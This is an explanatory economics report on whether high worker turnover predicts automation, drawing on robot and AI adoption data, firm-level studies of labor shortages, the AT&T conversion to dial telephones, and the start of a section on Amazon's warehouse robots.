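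Even within manufacturing, robots did not go mainly to the plants with the most turnover. The Census Bureau's *2018 Data Measures Automation in U.S. Businesses* (2020) reports that more than 30% of workers in transportation equipment, primary metals, and plastics and rubber were at sites with robots in 2018. Makers of durable goods, such as vehicles and metals, had a monthly separation rate of 2.3% in 2025, compared with 2.7% for makers of nondurable goods, such as food and plastics. The International Federation of Robotics' *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026) reports that carmakers bought 13,500 of the 38,000 industrial robots installed in the US in 2025. Car plants pay high wages, make the same part thousands of times, and often run around the clock, all of which help a robot pay for itself.

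Recent growth fits the claim better than totals do. The federation attributes the 11% rise in US robot installations in 2025 to the food industry and to sectors outside manufacturing, while carmakers bought 1% fewer robots than the year before. Robots may be spreading from low-turnover workplaces to higher-turnover ones, which would make high-turnover sectors late adopters.

### Cleaning, guarding and care

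Cleaners, security guards, child care workers and home care aides have a reputation for high turnover, but machines have taken over little of their work. These jobs appear to be counterexamples to the claim that high turnover predicts early automation, but their turnover is hard to measure because JOLTS has no separate rate for any of them. Cleaning and guarding companies are part of professional and business services, where turnover is 4.6% a month. Child care and home care are part of health care and social assistance, where it is 2.9%, below the national average of 3.3%.

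An average like that can hide large differences between occupations. Suppose a fifth of a sector's workers are home care aides, and 7% of them leave each month, compared with 1.9% of everyone else. The sector's monthly rate will be 0.2 × 7 + 0.8 × 1.9 = 2.9%. It will look more stable than the economy as a whole, even though the aides' turnover is 84% a year. If the hospitals in that sector then buy AI to write up doctors' notes, anyone reading the statistics will see a low-turnover sector adopting AI and learn nothing about the aides.

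The adoption figures have the same weakness. In the survey covering September 21 to October 4, 2026, 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses used AI, compared with 24.6% of all businesses, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Nursing homes and similar residential facilities were about half as likely to use it as outpatient providers such as doctors' offices. Even this split doesn't isolate home care, because official statistics group home health agencies with doctors' offices and count nonmedical home care as social assistance.

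The closest category to cleaning and guarding is administrative and support services, which ranked near the middle for AI use in an earlier round of the Census survey. But a cleaning company that uses a chatbot to write bids counts as an AI user even if people still do all the cleaning. Bonney and colleagues found that businesses used AI most often for sales and marketing, and least often for production, distribution and sourcing. When a company with high turnover adopts AI, it may well use it in its office and not in the jobs that people keep leaving.

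Robots are scarce in high-turnover service work. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) reports that companies worldwide sold almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, including 117,000 for transport and logistics. That leaves roughly 130,000 for all other uses, including cleaning, hospitals, farms and hotels. By comparison, hotels and restaurants in the US alone employ about 14 million people.

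A defender of the claim could fairly reply that it covers only jobs machines can do. A floor-scrubbing robot can clean an empty supermarket aisle, but not a cluttered bathroom, and no robot can look after a room of toddlers. This limit applies to most of the economy. In the survey described in *The Robots Nobody Bought*, 71% of firms said robots were "not applicable to this business", and businesses most often give the same reason for not planning to use AI.

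But the reply narrows the claim to jobs that machines can already do. Turnover would affect which of those jobs are automated first, so a forecaster would have to establish technical feasibility before considering turnover. Sector averages can't test this narrower claim, because they combine jobs that machines could do with jobs they couldn't. Comparing similar companies, such as cleaning firms with different turnover, would be a better test.

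### Did adoption slow when quits fell?

Americans quit their jobs at unusually high rates in 2021 and 2022, and then much less often. If quits strongly influenced automation, adoption should have slowed afterward.

| Year | Quits, % a month | Job openings rate, % | Industrial robots installed in the US | Businesses using AI to produce goods or services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2.7 | 6.4 | fewer than 38,000 | no data |
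| 2022 | 2.8 | 6.8 | more than 38,000 | no data |
| 2023 | 2.4 | 5.6 | about 37,500 | 3.7% (September) |
| 2024 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 34,164 | about 5% (early in the year) |
| 2025 | 2.0 | 4.3 | 38,000 | about 10% (late in the year) |

AI use nearly tripled between September 2023 and late 2025, according to Census figures in *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026), while the quit rate fell by about a sixth. This is the opposite of what the claim would suggest. Businesses expected the growth in AI use. At the start of 2025, about 9% planned to use AI within six months, and by the end of June roughly that share did (Federal Reserve, 2026).

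The series breaks in November 2025, when the Census Bureau began asking about AI in any business function instead of only in producing goods or services. On the broader question, use rose from 17.3% that month to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied. Willison found that the bureau then changed the wording again, after a presidential order, to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The first two results under that wording were 24.2% and 25.0%, so the new name doesn't seem to have confused many people. The quit rate stayed close to 2% throughout this period.

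AI use probably rose while quits fell because of when the technology arrived. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) shows that the share of businesses paying for AI rose sharply after ChatGPT's launch in late 2022 and passed half by September 2026. This figure is higher than the Census Bureau's because it measures something different. Employers short of staff in 2021 could not have bought ChatGPT. The national trend therefore shows that AI use can spread quickly while quits are falling, but not whether it would have spread faster if quits had stayed high. Finance is a smaller example of AI spreading without high quits. Its quit rate was 1.3% in both 2021 and 2025, and more than a third of its businesses now use AI.

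Robot installations fit the claim better at first. They were high in 2022, when quits peaked, and then fell for two years, including a 9% drop in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025 Industrial Robots* (2025). But installations recovered in 2025 even though quits had edged down again. Manufacturing Dive (2026) ranks 2025 as the third-best year on record, after 2018 and 2022. Interest rates also rose sharply in 2022 and 2023, which made large machines more expensive to finance, so the earlier decline may have had nothing to do with quits.

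The changes within manufacturing also don't fit the claim well. Manufacturing's quit rate fell from 2.4% a month in 2021 to 1.4% in 2025, the largest proportional fall of the 12 sectors. Carmakers still bought almost as many robots in 2025 as in 2024. The food industry bought more, although the quit rate among makers of nondurable goods, which include food, fell from 1.8% to 1.6% between those two years.

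Turnover might still predict automation, but with a delay. A factory that couldn't keep its workers in 2022 might have spent a year choosing a robot and another year installing it, so the robots of 2025 would partly reflect the quits of 2022. But with the same delay, the robots of 2022 would reflect conditions in 2019 or 2020, before quits surged. With only one peak in quits and one recovery in robot sales, it is easy to find a delay that fits, but there is no second cycle to check it against.

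## Do firms that cannot find workers automate more?

Firms that struggle to find workers tend to invest more in labor-saving technology than similar firms that don't. The effect is usually modest and is clearest in factories. But nearly all of the research measures labor scarcity or hiring difficulty rather than turnover. The few studies of turnover look at patents and productivity, and they don't suggest that losing workers pushes firms toward new technology.

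### What US companies tell investors

Most US companies don't publish how many workers they lose or how long their jobs stay unfilled, so some economists use earnings calls instead. These are quarterly conference calls in which executives discuss results with investors and analysts. Harford, He and Qiu (2026) analyzed 119,004 transcripts from 4,261 listed US firms between 2005 and 2021 for *Firm-Level Labor Shortage Exposure*. They trained a language model to recognize sentences about labor shortages, including indirect ones about wage pressure or staffing constraints. A firm's exposure in a given year is the share of sentences in its calls that the model flagged.

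Firms with more exposure spent more on capital and research the following year, and they invested more in AI staff and AI patents. Over the next three years they also produced more patents on production processes, but not clearly more patents of other kinds. This difference is the best evidence that these firms were trying to save labor, since a firm that was just booming would probably have invented new products too. Exposed firms also had fewer employees per million dollars of assets, but this is weaker evidence because a firm that can't fill its posts will have fewer employees whether or not it automates.

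This measure of labor scarcity rose after the 2017 changes to US immigration policy and the extra unemployment benefits of 2020, both of which reduced the supply of workers. The most exposed industries included construction, transportation and legal services, and restaurants and bars became more prominent on the list during the pandemic. Restaurants and bars are known for losing most of their staff every year, but law firms are not, so ranking industries by this measure would give a different order from ranking them by turnover.

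Firms that were short of cash raised wages more than other firms and invested less in labor-saving technology, probably because an employer can pay for a raise out of each week's sales but needs most of the money for a machine up front. All the firms in the data were publicly traded, so a family restaurant would usually find it even harder to finance a machine. If employers with high turnover also tend to have thin profits, many of them will respond to hiring trouble by paying more.

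Firms that faced labor shortages repeatedly increased their research and process patents more than firms that faced them once. That makes sense, because a machine takes years to pay for itself. It also slightly supports the claim that turnover predicts automation, since a chain that loses most of its cooks every year should have a stronger reason to invest in machines than one that had a single bad hiring season.

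Kalyani and Ozkan (2025), in *Theory Meets Textual Analysis*, used about 250,000 earnings calls by some 6,200 US companies between 2002 and 2025 to estimate each firm's labor cost pressure, meaning the change in what it costs the firm to get a little more work done by people. The measure mostly reflects pay, although their model also includes turnover costs through hiring, training and retention. They counted sentences on eight topics and checked which ones went with higher spending on materials relative to sales, reasoning that a firm uses more of its other inputs when labor becomes more expensive. Talk of labor costs predicted this spending well. Once they had accounted for talk of costs, talk of shortages did not reliably improve the prediction, and neither did talk of hiring and training, the closest of the eight topics to turnover.

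When labor cost pressure rose by one percentage point, firms spent 2.6% more on capital over the following year. In the industries with the most routine manual work, they spent 4.2% more, compared with 2.2% in those with the least. Labor cost pressure has a standard deviation of about two points, so an unusually bad year for labor costs might raise a firm's capital spending by 5%, or by 8% where the work is routine and manual.

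Capital spending includes trucks and buildings, so it isn't the same as automation. A company with a full order book might complain about labor and buy equipment without wanting to replace anyone. Kalyani and Ozkan partly addressed this by comparing each firm with itself over time and controlling for how optimistic its executives sounded. They also tracked productivity. In industries with a lot of routine manual work, sales per employee were nearly 1% higher three years after a rise in labor cost pressure, as one would expect if machines had taken over some of the work. Productivity didn't change in industries with little such work, so the extra spending there may have had nothing to do with automation.

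ITIF (2024), a Washington think tank, describes earlier research by Mick Dueholm and colleagues in which firms that mentioned labor shortages on earnings calls were also much more likely to mention automation. But executives have a reason to mention the two together, because saying that they are automating reassures investors worried about labor costs.

Higher labor costs led to higher prices in services such as hotels and restaurants, but had almost no effect on prices in manufacturing. Kalyani and Ozkan argue that manufacturers automate instead of raising prices. An earlier study they cite, by Heise and colleagues, found a similar pattern but attributed it to import competition and the growing dominance of large firms. A factory that competes with Chinese suppliers may be unable to raise its prices whether it automates or not.

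### Hiring difficulty in German firms

German data are better suited to the question because the national employment agency's research institute asks employers directly about both staffing problems and technology. In *Robots and Firm Investment*, Benmelech and Zator (2023) compared employers that reported difficulty finding workers in 2014, which is again a measure of scarcity, with others of similar size in the same industry. Two years later, the employers that had reported difficulty rated their use of automation and digital technology higher by 10% to 15% of a standard deviation. If use of technology follows a bell curve, that would move a typical employer from the middle of the ranking to about the 55th percentile. The comparison gave a similar result for the change in the number of robots between 2014 and 2018.

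Automation could also cause hiring trouble, since a firm with sophisticated machines may struggle to find people who can run them. Benmelech and Zator therefore replaced each firm's own answer about hiring trouble with the share of other firms in its district that reported it. Firms in districts at the 90th percentile of hiring difficulty used more technology than firms in districts at the 10th, by about 10% of a standard deviation. The effect was stronger among firms that exported at least a fifth of their output. Exporters depend less on local customers, so a local boom is less likely to have caused both the hiring trouble and the investment.

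Employers who complained of high labor costs did not use more technology, which seems to conflict with the American results. Benmelech and Zator suggest that German wage agreements keep pay from adjusting, so labor shortages show up as unfilled jobs. If so, wages are a good sign of labor shortages in the US but a poor one in Germany.

Hiring difficulty led to more robots only in manufacturing and mining. In other industries robots were so rare that it made no difference. Retailers, hotels and restaurants with hiring trouble used more digital technology, which is encouraging for the claim because these sectors have high turnover. But in finance, professional services, education and health, firms with hiring trouble used less. *Digitization and Automation*, Zator's earlier version of part of this research, also found a negative effect in information technology and finance. Technology and workers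 mostly complement each other in those industries, so a bank that can't hire programmers may have to postpone its new software. *No Teens, No Tech* also reports that shortages of young workers hinder firms' investment in technology.

### Which shortages lead to AI?

If high turnover in low-wage jobs were driving the adoption of AI, firms that couldn't fill those jobs should be among the first to use it. Carioli, Czarnitzki and Fernández (2026), in *Evidence on the Adoption of Artificial Intelligence*, found that a different kind of shortage mattered. They used a survey of 2,973 German firms and counted the vacancies each firm failed to fill as planned in 2017, because it found nobody, found someone late, or hired someone without the right qualifications. They then checked which firms had started using AI by the next year's survey.

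Only 86 firms had adopted AI, about 46 with a shortage of workers and 40 without. That was 4.2% of firms with a shortage and 2.1% of the rest. After allowing for size, research spending, industry and other differences, Carioli and colleagues estimated that an average firm with no unfilled posts had a 2.4% chance of adopting AI. Five unfilled posts raised that chance by 2.2 percentage points, nearly doubling it, while five more employees raised it by only 0.2 points.

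More unfilled posts went with more AI only among firms looking for graduates, or for people trained in science, engineering, mathematics or computing. Among firms whose vacancies didn't require a degree, the estimated link was slightly negative. A warehouse that can't keep its packers would belong to this second group.

That counts against low-wage turnover as a cause of AI adoption, but the evidence has two limits. The survey covers manufacturing and business services, so it leaves out restaurants, shops and care homes. And the AI of 2018, mostly machine learning and image recognition, couldn't pack boxes. An employer short of packers might have bought a conveyor or a robot instead, which would not have been counted in the survey's AI question unless the equipment used AI.

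A firm could also be short of computer scientists because it plans to use AI. To deal with this, Carioli and colleagues predicted each firm's shortage from the number of people who worked at bankrupt firms in the same district and the number of vacancies at similar firms nearby. The estimated effect of a shortage on AI adoption roughly doubled. But nearly all the predictive power came from the vacancies at nearby firms. In a district with a booming software industry, those firms will have many vacancies and everyone will be trying AI, so this method doesn't fully separate the two explanations.

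The pattern lasted into the period of generative AI. Firms that had reported any shortage in 2017 were about four percentage points more likely to report using AI in the surveys of 2021, 2023 or 2025. Having any shortage predicted AI use better than the number of unfilled posts did. If each unfilled post pushed a firm toward AI, the number should have mattered more, so some of the four-point difference may reflect the kind of firm that reports shortages.

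This is hard to reconcile with Zator's finding that labor shortages hold back technology in finance and information technology. The makeup of Carioli and colleagues' sample may partly explain the difference, since 45% of the firms were manufacturers and only 7% were in finance or software.

In summer 2026, Rost and Stephany ran an experiment with German managers that compared the effect of hiring difficulty with that of the work itself (*Will AI Replace Juniors?*, 2026). They asked managers at 1,435 firms to imagine a lasting need for extra capacity in entry-level work. A random half read about standardized tasks, such as maintaining data or answering routine customer questions. The other half read about tasks that needed judgment and knowledge of the context, such as preparing individual recommendations. All then rated how likely they were to use AI instead of hiring someone, from 1 (very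 unlikely) to 5 (very likely).

The average answer was 3.2 for standardized tasks and about half a point lower for complex ones. Rost and Stephany also asked how hard it was to find entry-level staff, again on a five-point scale, but hiring difficulty made much less difference than the type of task. Each extra point of difficulty in hiring people with vocational training was associated with a 0.07-point rise in willingness to use AI, which could easily be chance. For graduates the estimate was slightly negative, the opposite of what Carioli and colleagues' results would suggest.

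Taken at face value, the estimates imply that a firm with the greatest difficulty hiring vocational staff would score only about 0.26 higher on willingness to use AI than a firm with none, half the effect of making the task simpler. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Rost and Stephany randomized only the task, and firms with hiring trouble may differ in other ways. Managers were also stating intentions, and they were thinking about extra capacity, not about replacing someone who had just quit. Still, their hiring trouble was real, and it predicted their willingness to use AI less strongly than whether they already used it. Managers who used AI at least several times a week scored 0.39 higher.

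### When the supply of workers changes

In surveys, some hidden difference between firms could always explain both their hiring trouble and their use of technology. Changes in population or immigration policy offer a cleaner test, because individual employers don't choose them.

IZA's *Immigration or automation?* (2022) summarizes a study by Katja Mann and Dario Pozzoli of Danish firms from 1995 to 2019. Migrants from outside the West had increased the supply of low-skilled labor much more in some municipalities than in others. Mann and Pozzoli predicted each municipality's migrant share from where people of each nationality had lived in 1993, before robots were common. Comparing actual migrant shares could have been misleading, because migrants may move to where jobs are plentiful, and firms there may be buying robots for the same reason. If 2% of Denmark's residents from one country lived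 in a particular town in 1993, and 10,000 more people later arrived from that country, the method would assign 200 of them to that town, regardless of the local economy.

A one-percentage-point rise in the migrant share reduced the probability that a firm adopted robots by 7%. Firms in municipalities with more migrants also imported robots of lower total value. The result depends on the assumption that firms in places with migrant communities in 1993 had no other reason to buy fewer robots later. That assumption could fail for a city that was already moving from factories to offices.

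Mann and Pozzoli studied scarcity and don't show what happened to turnover. Migration may even have raised turnover where it reduced robot use, because turnover tends to stay high when workers are easy to replace.

Aging gives a clearer example of scarcity and turnover moving in opposite directions. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022) found in *Demographics and Automation* that countries whose workforces aged faster adopted more robots, and that the effect was larger in industries that relied on middle-aged workers. They argue this is because aging creates a shortage of people in the prime years for manual production work. But older workers tend to quit less often than younger ones, so an aging country should have more robots and, if anything, lower turnover. This may partly explain why a ranking by turnover predicts so poorly where robots are.

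In 1964, the US government ended the bracero program, under which Mexican men worked on US farms on short contracts. It hoped to raise wages for American farm workers by shutting out almost half a million seasonal workers. *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (Clemens, Lewis and Postel, 2018) compared states that had depended on braceros with states that had used few or none. Farm wages rose no faster in the states that lost their braceros than in the others. Farmers changed how they grew their crops where they could, as California tomato growers did by switching within a few years to a harvesting machine that already existed. Growers of crops that no machine could pick, such as asparagus, cut production.

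The shortage also changed what people invented. San (2023), in *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*, matched patents to crops and found a sharp increase in inventions for the crops that had relied most on braceros, especially for the tasks that took the most labor. Scarcity can therefore affect which tasks machines are able to do, as well as whether firms adopt them, though with a delay.

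Before 1964, these farms had extremely high turnover by the usual definition, which counts the end of a seasonal job as a separation. A grower might lose every picker each autumn and hire a new crew the next summer. As long as the program supplied the crews, most tomato growers did without the machine. They bought it when they could no longer replace the people who left. One historical case can't settle the question, and a contract that ends on schedule disrupts a farm less than a worker who quits mid-harvest. But in this case, high turnover did not lead most growers to automate until workers became scarce.

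### Studies of turnover itself

Grinza and Quatraro (2019), in *Workers’ replacements and firms’ innovation dynamics*, come closest to testing whether turnover helps or hinders new technology. They used employment records from Veneto, an industrial region in northeastern Italy, for 1995 to 2001. Their 1,565 yearly observations cover manufacturers with at least 50 employees in chemicals, metals and machinery, electronics, and vehicles. For each firm they calculated

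excess turnover = hires + separations − change in employment (ignoring its sign)

The average firm had 153 employees, hired 27 people a year and lost 22. It grew by five, so its excess turnover was 27 + 22 − 5 = 44, or twice the 22 workers it replaced. Excess turnover suits the claim about automation better than an ordinary separation rate because it leaves out layoffs that shrink a firm and counts only departures that led to a replacement.

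Firms that replaced more workers applied for fewer patents the following year. In Grinza and Quatraro's model, the expected number of patents is proportional to

exp(−1.08 × excess turnover rate)

where the rate is excess turnover divided by average employment. Replacing five more workers out of every 100 raises the rate by 0.10, which cuts expected patents by about 10%, since exp(−0.108) is 0.90. Their explanation is that workers take unwritten know-how with them when they leave. The effect was larger in young firms and in those with more than 250 employees. It was close to zero in firms that replaced fewer than 5% of their workers a year.

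The main estimates largely compare different firms, so poor management could produce the same pattern by driving people away and discouraging invention. Patents are also a poor measure of adoption. A restaurant can buy a robot fryer without inventing one, even if its cooks leave every few months. The result is more relevant to a factory that designs or adapts its own production equipment, where experienced workers know what goes wrong.

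Harford and colleagues found that American firms with labor shortages produced more patents on production processes. Italian firms with high turnover, by contrast, produced fewer patents overall. The countries, periods and kinds of patent differ, so the two results don't contradict each other. But they are a good reason not to assume that findings about labor scarcity also apply to turnover.

Grinza (2021) found in *Worker Flows, Reallocation Dynamics, and Firm Productivity* that replacing workers raised productivity up to a point and reduced it beyond that. Siebert and colleagues found a similar pattern in British clothing shops.

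### From scarcity to turnover

Turnover and scarcity both leave posts empty, and simple arithmetic connects them:

days a post is empty per year ≈ separations per post per year × days to fill it

Suppose a restaurant has turnover of 150% a year and fills a post in five days, so each post is empty for about 7.5 days a year. An engineering firm has turnover of 20% but takes 90 days to fill a post, so each of its posts is empty for about 18 days a year. In a survey of unfilled vacancies, the engineering firm will appear to have the problem, even though the restaurant hires more than seven times as often per post. The studies of scarcity mostly describe employers like the engineering firm.

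Many vacancies also arise without anyone leaving. In Benmelech and Zator's data, employment at firms with robots grew ten percentage points more over five years than at firms without them. Some of the firms with robots probably had trouble hiring because they were expanding. A growing firm can install a machine to handle new orders, while a firm that keeps refilling the same jobs has to justify the machine by its savings on existing output.

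Results on labor scarcity should apply best to employers who lose many workers and can't replace them quickly. Suppose hiring becomes harder everywhere, and each post takes 20 days longer to fill. The engineering firm's posts would each be empty for an average of four more days a year, and the restaurant's for about 30 more. High turnover multiplies the effect of a shortage, as it does in Leduc and Liu's model.

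Grinza and Quatraro's results fit this idea. Turnover had a large effect on patents at firms outside industrial districts, but no clear effect inside them, where many similar companies cluster together and experienced replacements live nearby. If automation works the same way, turnover will help predict which firms automate first when workers are scarce, but will be of little use when workers are plentiful. A direct test would compare high-turnover and low-turnover firms that face the same shortage and could buy the same machine, but none of these studies does this.

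## Did turnover cause the automation of telephone operators?

Turnover may have contributed, but city size explains much better where the machines arrived first. AT&T, which ran most of the US telephone network, employed more than 100,000 operators in the 1920s to connect calls by hand. It replaced most of their work with a single technology. AT&T could have used this technology in every city it served but installed it decades apart, so we can check what the early cities had in common.

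### From switchboard to dial

Before dial telephones, a caller picked up the receiver and a lamp lit up on a switchboard at the local telephone exchange. An operator plugged a cord into the caller's line, asked for the number, and connected the call with the other end of the cord. In a city with several exchanges, she usually passed the call to a second operator, who found the right line, checked that it was free and connected the call. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) reports that the first operator might connect 200 to 300 calls an hour at peak times, and the second 800 to 1,000. The first operator also timed calls and wrote out the billing tickets.

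Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented an automatic switch in 1889. He was supposedly angry that the local operator was sending his customers to her husband, a rival undertaker. In his system, each turn of a dial sent electrical pulses that moved switches at the exchange until the two lines were connected.

In *Machine Switching for the Bell System*, AT&T engineers Gherardi and Charlesworth (1920) explained how closely the company's version of machine switching followed the operator's steps. When a caller lifted the receiver, the machine found the line and sent a dial tone, which replaced the operator's "Number, please." A device called a sender stored the number as the caller dialed it and picked a free line to the other exchange. A switch there tested whether the number was busy and, if not, rang the bell. Operators still handled long-distance calls, inquiries and emergencies,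 but AT&T expected to need 70% to 80% fewer of them in large cities.

### Turnover and the "labor problem"

*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2020) cites internal AT&T memos that put operator turnover at up to 40% a year. The company's annual report for 1919 suggests a higher peak, with turnover at one time reaching a rate of 80,000 operators a year. AT&T's regional companies had 209,860 employees at the end of 1919. If between half and two-thirds of them were operators, the peak rate was between 57% and 76%.

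Neither figure is extreme, since 40% is about today's US average and Ford's turnover in 1913 was far higher. But operators were much harder to replace than Ford's assembly-line workers. They needed months of practice to handle several calls at once, according to *Goodbye, Operator* (Price, 2019). In its annual report, AT&T blamed poor service on the large number of inexperienced operators.

Like Ford, the company tried paying people to stay. Operators at the Cleveland exchanges had just received a raise and a bonus for good attendance, according to the magazine issue that carried Gherardi and Charlesworth's article. The exchanges were also rewarding employees who found recruits, and had borrowed operators from Chicago.

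In 1917, Gherardi recommended that AT&T's regional companies adopt dial switching in large cities. His reasons included cost, speed, accuracy, versatility, customers' opinions and the severity of the "labor problem", which Feigenbaum and Gross describe as a shortage of qualified operators accompanied by rising wages. This was labor scarcity rather than turnover, and AT&T had partly created it by hiring almost only young, white, American-born women. In a 1930 memo, the company warned that if growth continued, it would need most of the young women in American cities within a few years.

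But turnover must have made the shortage worse. The telephone industry had about 73,000 operators in 1910 and 135,000 in 1920, so it needed roughly 6,000 extra operators a year to grow. With an average of 104,000 operators and turnover of 40%, it also needed about 42,000 a year to replace those who left. Halving turnover would have reduced hiring by more than three times as much as stopping growth. This is the best reason to think turnover played a part in AT&T's decision, even though the company's stated worries were about supply and wages.

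### Large cities converted first

AT&T's engineers were also worried about the size of the network. With n subscribers, the number of possible connections is

n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

Doubling the number of telephone subscribers roughly quadruples the possible connections between them. A town with 2,000 subscribers has about 2 million possible connections, and a city with 45,000 has just over a billion. As a network grew, operators had to reach more positions on the switchboard and learn the names of more exchanges, and calls passed through more operators.

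Feigenbaum and Gross therefore treat the cost of manual switching as proportional to the square of the number of subscribers. If a machine lowers the cost per possible connection from c to c′, it saves about

(c − c′) × n² ÷ 2

The city in the example has 22.5 times as many subscribers as the town, but the machine would save it about 500 times as much. This surely exaggerates the difference, since nobody calls all the other subscribers. In the industry as a whole, employees per million calls fell from 15.5 in 1902 to 12.0 in 1917, when nearly all switching was still manual. But even if costs rose much more slowly than the square of the number of subscribers, a large city could spread the price of the equipment over more calls.

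Feigenbaum and Gross used AT&T's records and thousands of newspaper pages to find out when cities converted to dial service. Of the 50 largest cities in their sample in 1910, 98% had at least some dial service by 1940. The share was 79% for the next 50, 31% for cities ranked 101 to 500, and 7% for the rest. Across 2,991 cities, a city with twice the adult population of another was about nine percentage points more likely to have dial service by 1940. Among cities that had converted by then, a city with twice the population of another converted a little over a year earlier on average.

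The local labor market made no clear difference to whether or when a city converted. Feigenbaum and Gross measured how tight it was by the share of young, white, American-born women who had jobs in 1910. Among cities of similar size in the same state, those with a share ten points higher were only one percentage point more likely to have converted by 1940. Among cities that did convert, those with a share ten points higher converted about five months later. Both differences could be due to chance. Young women's employment also didn't rise in the years before a city converted, although the share of them working as operators was growing quickly. The pressure seems to have come from AT&T's own growth, not from other employers competing for the same women.

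Feigenbaum and Gross had no turnover rates for individual cities, so this is evidence about scarcity rather than turnover. The employment share is also a rough measure of scarcity, because it could be high either when employers were desperate for workers or when many women wanted jobs.

Comparing cities also can't show the effect of a pressure that all of them faced at once. Price argues that wage inflation during and after the First World War was probably the main reason AT&T turned to automation. This could be true even though city size determined where the company began. But AT&T had been testing and studying automatic switching almost continuously since 1907, and Gherardi made his recommendation in 1917, so the jump in wages after the war could have sped up the plan but can't have started it.

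The same objection applies to the popular story that a strike by New England operators in April 1919 persuaded the telephone company to depend less on operators. Mass Moments' *April 20, 1919* makes this claim, but the recommendation was already two years old by then. Feigenbaum and Gross (2020) found that cities with unionized operators were about nine percentage points more likely to convert by 1940, while a past strike had no clear effect.

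Turnover could still have influenced when individual cities converted. Population and all the other characteristics in that paper explain only about a quarter of the variation in which cities had converted by 1940. Lawrence, a Massachusetts mill city, got dial service in December 1924, but Lowell, a similar city ten miles away, didn't get it until March 1939. The managers of AT&T's regional companies chose the dates, and some of them may have been more frustrated than others by having to keep hiring operators. Without local turnover records, we can't tell whether this affected their choices.

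### Why it took until 1978

The first automatic exchange opened in La Porte, Indiana, in 1892, three years after Strowger invented the automatic switch. AT&T didn't offer dial service until November 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia. By 1930, 32% of its telephones were on dial, and by 1940, 60%. The Depression and wartime limits on copper slowed the work for a few years. AT&T converted its last manual exchange, on California's Santa Catalina Island, in June 1978, 89 years after Strowger's invention.

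At first, automatic switching equipment wasn't good enough for a large network. AT&T tested it in the early 1900s and found no real savings, and it took about another decade to match operators on speed and accuracy. Small independent companies had more use for it, because rural exchanges with few calls had trouble staffing a switchboard day and night. Still, only about 300,000 of more than 11 million US subscribers had automatic service in 1910, according to Price.

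AT&T also had to change almost all of the telephone system around the operator. Its telephones had no dials, and each number was four digits preceded by the name of an exchange, which a caller could say to an operator but not dial. AT&T solved this by printing letters on the dial, so that a caller could reach "PENnsylvania 5280" by dialing P, E, N and then the digits. According to Gherardi and Charlesworth, no satisfactory numbering system existed for automatic switching in the largest cities until AT&T's staff worked this out.

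Exchanges in a large city converted one at a time, so machines and operators had to be able to pass calls to each other. When someone dialed a number served by a manual exchange, the machine displayed it in lights for an operator there to connect. AT&T's factories had to make 3,000 new kinds of parts. The company also needed new directories, new ways to bill for calls, technicians to maintain the machines, and regulators' approval to change its prices, and it had to teach its customers to dial. Each exchange typically took two or three years to prepare.

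Feigenbaum and Gross contrast this with a robot that checks supermarket shelves for missing products, which a store can introduce without changing much else. They use a simple model to show why a task connected to many others is slower to automate. Each of the company's activities, such as billing, involves a task of its own and also depends on one shared task, in this case connecting calls. The cost of an activity is

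1 − (α ÷ 2) × number of the two tasks automated − β (if both are manual or both automated)

Here α is the saving from automating both tasks, and β is the benefit of using methods that fit together. Suppose an activity would cost $1 without any savings. Automating either task saves 10 cents, and using methods that fit together saves 15 cents.

| What the company automates | Cost of the activity |
|---|---|
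| Nothing | 85 cents |
| Only the switching | 90 cents |
| Both tasks | 65 cents |

The machine is cheaper than the operator, but installing it alone raises the total cost because it doesn't fit the way the company does its billing. Automating the billing as well would make the system much cheaper to run, but the company must first pay to change all its activities.

Suppose operators start quitting more often, so that automating the switching saves 12 cents instead of 10. Automating only the switching would still raise the cost, from 85 cents to 88. Higher turnover would justify that change alone only if it pushed the saving above 15 cents. Otherwise, turnover would matter only once the company was close to being able to change everything else.

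Interdependence best explains the delay before 1919. By then, AT&T had solved most of the general problems and could reuse the solutions in each new city. The remaining delay came largely from small places, where the savings took much longer to cover the cost of the equipment. In 1940, 43.5% of Americans still lived in rural areas, and Santa Catalina had only about 2,000 residents when it converted.

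AT&T's position as a regulated monopoly probably doesn't explain the delay. Regulators let it charge enough to earn a return on its equipment, which gave it a reason to buy more. Britain and Australia, where state-owned postal services ran the telephones, were also slow. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, while Australia took from 1912 to 1991.

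### What turnover would have told a forecaster

In 1900, telephone operators quit often and a machine could already connect calls. A forecaster who knew this might have picked the right job to be automated but expected it to happen too soon. About 97% of subscribers still relied on operators in 1910, and the number of operators in the telephone industry kept growing, reaching 182,000 in 1930, even as dial service spread.

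Turnover would also have been mostly the wrong reason to expect the automation of telephone operators. Ranking jobs by turnover alone would have put Detroit's car workers far ahead of operators. A forecaster could have got a good idea of where dial service would arrive first from city populations, without knowing how many operators quit. Turnover may have made the change easier once AT&T had decided on it. The company maintained that normal departures and retirements covered most of the lost jobs, though ETHW's *Telephone Operators* notes that unions disagreed.

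To predict the date correctly, the forecaster would have had to ask what else AT&T needed to change before callers could do without an operator. In 1900, that would have included telephones, numbers, directories and bills, and a higher quit rate would not have made any of them easier to replace. AEI's *To Understand AI Adoption, Focus on the Interdependencies* recommends asking the same question about AI.

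## Why did warehouses take up robots early?

Warehouses took up robots early mainly because the first job they gave robots, carrying shelves across a flat floor, was easy to automate and saved workers miles of walking. Amazon, the best-documented case, has had extremely high turnover, but its managers tolerated and even encouraged it while the robots were spreading. Turnover became a concern later, when Amazon's researchers predicted that the company would run out of people to hire.

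### From moving shelves to picking up goods

In 2012 Amazon bought the robot maker Kiva Systems for $775 million, according to Fortune (2025). Kiva's low, wheeled robots drive under a set of shelves, lift it and carry it to a worker, who takes out the goods. Workers no longer had to walk around the warehouse to find the goods.

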